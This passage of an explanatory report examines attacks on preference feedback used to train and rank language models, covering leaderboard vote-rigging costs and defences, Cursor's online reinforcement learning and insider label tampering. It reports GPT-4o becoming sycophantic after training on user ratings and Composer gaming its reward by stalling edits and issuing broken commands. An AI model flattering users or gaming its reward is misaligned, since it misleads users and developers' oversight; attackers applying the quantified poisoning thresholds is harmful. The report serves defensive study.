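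Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts, for instance by language, and giving every group equal weight. Extra Hungarian prompts would then no longer increase the weight of Hungarian, but false votes in rare languages would have more effect. Suppose 40 languages count equally and one has 20 votes on a model. Flipping ten of those votes would change the model's average win rate by 1.25 percentage points. In a pooled count of 100,000 votes, ten flips would change it by 0.01 points. Weighting each language by its usual share of traffic would avoid both problems, provided the operator measured that share before the attack.

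### Limits on accounts and votes

Huang and colleagues estimate that their attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, nearly all of it to build the classifiers. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users. After the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, the site's developers began adding logins and more tests to detect bots.

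Limiting each account's activity works mainly because the attacker has to request so many pairs. If the site allowed 100 pairs per account, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up one place would take 180 accounts, and moving it to first place would take 2,060. Refusing repeated prompts would raise the attacker's costs further, because each prompt would need a new classifier at about $2.20. Moving up one place would then cost nearly $40,000, and reaching first place about $450,000. However, Min and colleagues found that their classifier also worked on unfamiliar prompts, so an attacker might avoid much of this expense.

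Filtering suspicious votes is less reliable. Min and colleagues tested several methods.

- Suspending accounts that made the same choice many times in a row removed 80% of the gain for an attacker who always abstained when the target was absent.
- A statistical test caught attackers whose votes differed from normal patterns. When one type of attacker cast about 20% of their votes normally, the test caught only 20% of them, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.
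- Discarding votes that contradicted a confident prediction from past results reduced the gain from 9 or 10 places to 6 or 7. Such a filter would also discard honest votes for surprising winners.

Huang and colleagues propose publishing slightly inaccurate scores so that attackers who imitate the public ranking can be detected. Adding more noise exposes more attackers but makes the published ranking less useful. They acknowledge that a rich enough attacker could hire many people whose votes would look legitimate.

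Users who often abstain from voting may not look suspicious for that alone, since most pairs shown never received a vote. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, published under the operator's earlier name, reports more than 3 million votes and tens of millions of pairs shown. Fleisig and colleagues recommend preventing users from viewing many pairs without voting on them.

Even with all these measures, voters still see each pair before answering, but they can answer fewer pairs and can't be sure which of their answers counted. An attacker who cannot tell which false votes passed the filter must cast extra ones to be safe, whereas the attackers in the theorems know that every flip reaches the learner.

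### How user ratings misled GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The account describes the ratings as one likely contributor and does not mention deliberate manipulation. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on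 short-term feedback.

OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, so the effect of a false rating depends partly on how much weight user ratings get. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a main signal and user ratings between 0 and 1. The main signal favors a balanced answer by 0.1, and users favor a flattering one by 0.5. If user ratings have a weight of 10%, the balanced answer scores higher, because its weighted advantage is 0.09 and the flattering answer's is 0.05. At a weight of 20%, the flattering answer scores higher, with an advantage of 0.10 against 0.08. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the result even if users' opinions stay the same.

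An attacker who supplies 5% of the ratings can shift the average rating by at most 0.05. If ratings have a 10% weight in the total reward, this adds at most 0.005, enough to change the order of two options only when the main signal scores them almost equally. Mixing signals protects rare behaviour less well than common behaviour. On an obscure topic where the attacker supplies every rating, the shift in total reward can reach 0.1, enough to overturn a preference of up to 0.11 in the main signal.

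Offline tests of the update looked good before release, and in trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Those trials relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were open to the same bias as the new training signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. An attack that promoted something users enjoy could also pass such trials.

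Sycophancy spread because the ratings of a very large number of honest users were biased in the same direction, so the case is weak evidence about what a small hostile group could do. It is stronger evidence that a developer can train on biased feedback and notice only after release.

Similar problems affect voting sites. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that benefits when buyers distrust public votes, examined 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward length, formatting and emojis, and that Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to exploit these preferences. In this account, the developer acts strategically while the voters are sincere. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) cites a case study in which rankings shifted when some voters were apathetic or voted arbitrarily.

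### Products that retrain within hours

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during its first year, so an attacker would have had few chances to respond to a changed model. Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, retrains far more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests the user's next edit and learns from whether the user accepts it. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor releases new versions of its larger coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours.

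Frequent updates let users see the effects of their feedback the same day, but each update pools a large amount of it. Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. An automated account making one request per second would supply about 0.02% of them, and an attacker would need about 46 such accounts to supply 1%. Each Composer update uses billions of tokens of user interactions because the training signal is too noisy for small batches. Cursor doesn't describe a limit on how much one user can contribute in its write-up of either system.

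A Cursor user sees each suggestion before responding to it, as a post-action attacker would. The user can compare versions of the model but can't learn how a single response changed it.

Jain gives a simplified version of Tab's reward that shows where an attack would have a lasting effect. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

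$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model gains by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

If honest users accept a useful suggestion 40% of the time, and a share $s$ of the people who see it are attackers who always reject it, the acceptance rate falls to $0.4(1-s)$. Once $s$ exceeds 37.5%, this rate is below 25% and the model learns to show nothing in that situation. Users then can't give the feedback that would correct it, except when the system occasionally shows a random suggestion. To promote a bad suggestion that honest users accept 10% of the time, attackers need only about 17% of the responses, but they must keep supplying them because honest users continue to see the suggestion and reject it. Attackers could reach either share for a little-used programming library, but not for common code.

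Composer drifted in the same direction without an attacker. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of responses containing edits fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward. In another case, the developers discarded examples containing invalid commands, and Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing a broken command on tasks it was likely to fail.

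Jackson and colleagues test each new Composer version for regressions before releasing it. These tests would probably catch an attack that damaged general coding ability, but they could miss one that only affected a situation they don't cover.

### Known attacks

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone steering a deployed language model with false preference labels. The vote-rigging studies all ran offline on past votes. Huang and colleagues include a note from Chatbot Arena's developers, who said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard as of January 2025.

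Bettors and model developers both have a motive to rig votes. Mousterou (2025) pointed out that Polymarket, a betting site, was taking bets on which model would lead the ranking at the end of that month. A forum user claimed to have rigged votes to profit from betting, but this is unconfirmed. Developers gain publicity and customers from a high rank, and they can recognise their own model more easily than anyone else can. Huang and colleagues note that a developer could log everything its model writes and look for matches.

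Attackers have tried to corrupt other systems that learn from users. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced groups of spammers regularly marked large numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't state how well they worked. He also describes users of the forum 4chan leaving thousands of one-star ratings to lower the rank of CNN's app.

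Gmail's spammers wrote the messages they later reported as harmless, an advantage that Arena voters lack. Bursztein recommends defending against such spammers by limiting the share of training data that any small group can supply, comparing each new model with the old one on the same traffic, and testing each new model on a fixed set of trusted examples. A share limit restricts attackers with few accounts. Comparing models is less useful when an attack unfolds slowly, since each version may differ only slightly from the last.

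The lack of confirmed cases of label corruption for language models is weak evidence that none has happened, because a false preference looks like a difference of opinion. Spam campaigns are easier to recognise because operators can inspect the messages.

### Annotators and insiders

Jain says that most other language-model providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers, and release new models every few months. An annotator in that setting sees each pair before labelling it but has little chance to see how the model changes in response.

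One annotator can still supply a large share of the labels in a particular language. With 1,000 annotators doing equal work, each supplies 0.1% of the labels. If only ten of them read Croatian, one hostile annotator supplies 10% of the labels on Croatian responses, enough to reverse a narrow preference. Companies can give the same pair to several annotators and look for people who often disagree with the others, but only the same ten annotators can check the Croatian labels.

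Someone with write access to the stored labels comes closest to the attacker in the theorems. Such an insider can change other people's answers, choose among all the pairs and act after seeing how honest labellers voted. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports research showing how much this freedom could affect a ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. The instability appeared on nearly every platform the researchers examined, although on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, changing the top model required removing 2.74% of the votes.

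These removals are a worst case, chosen with knowledge of every vote. A member of the public can only add votes, which is why the rigging studies report vote counts hundreds of times larger. An insider who reversed such votes instead of removing them would need to change about half as many, since each reversal removes a loss and adds a win.

Delay doesn't protect a system against an insider the way it does against the public. While labels wait for the next training run, an insider can read the whole batch and choose the most useful ones to change, which an interceptor who handles answers one at a time cannot do. Account limits and tests of voting patterns would not reveal the changes, because the altered labels belong to honest people. To find them, a developer would have to compare the training records with a separate copy of the labellers' original answers.
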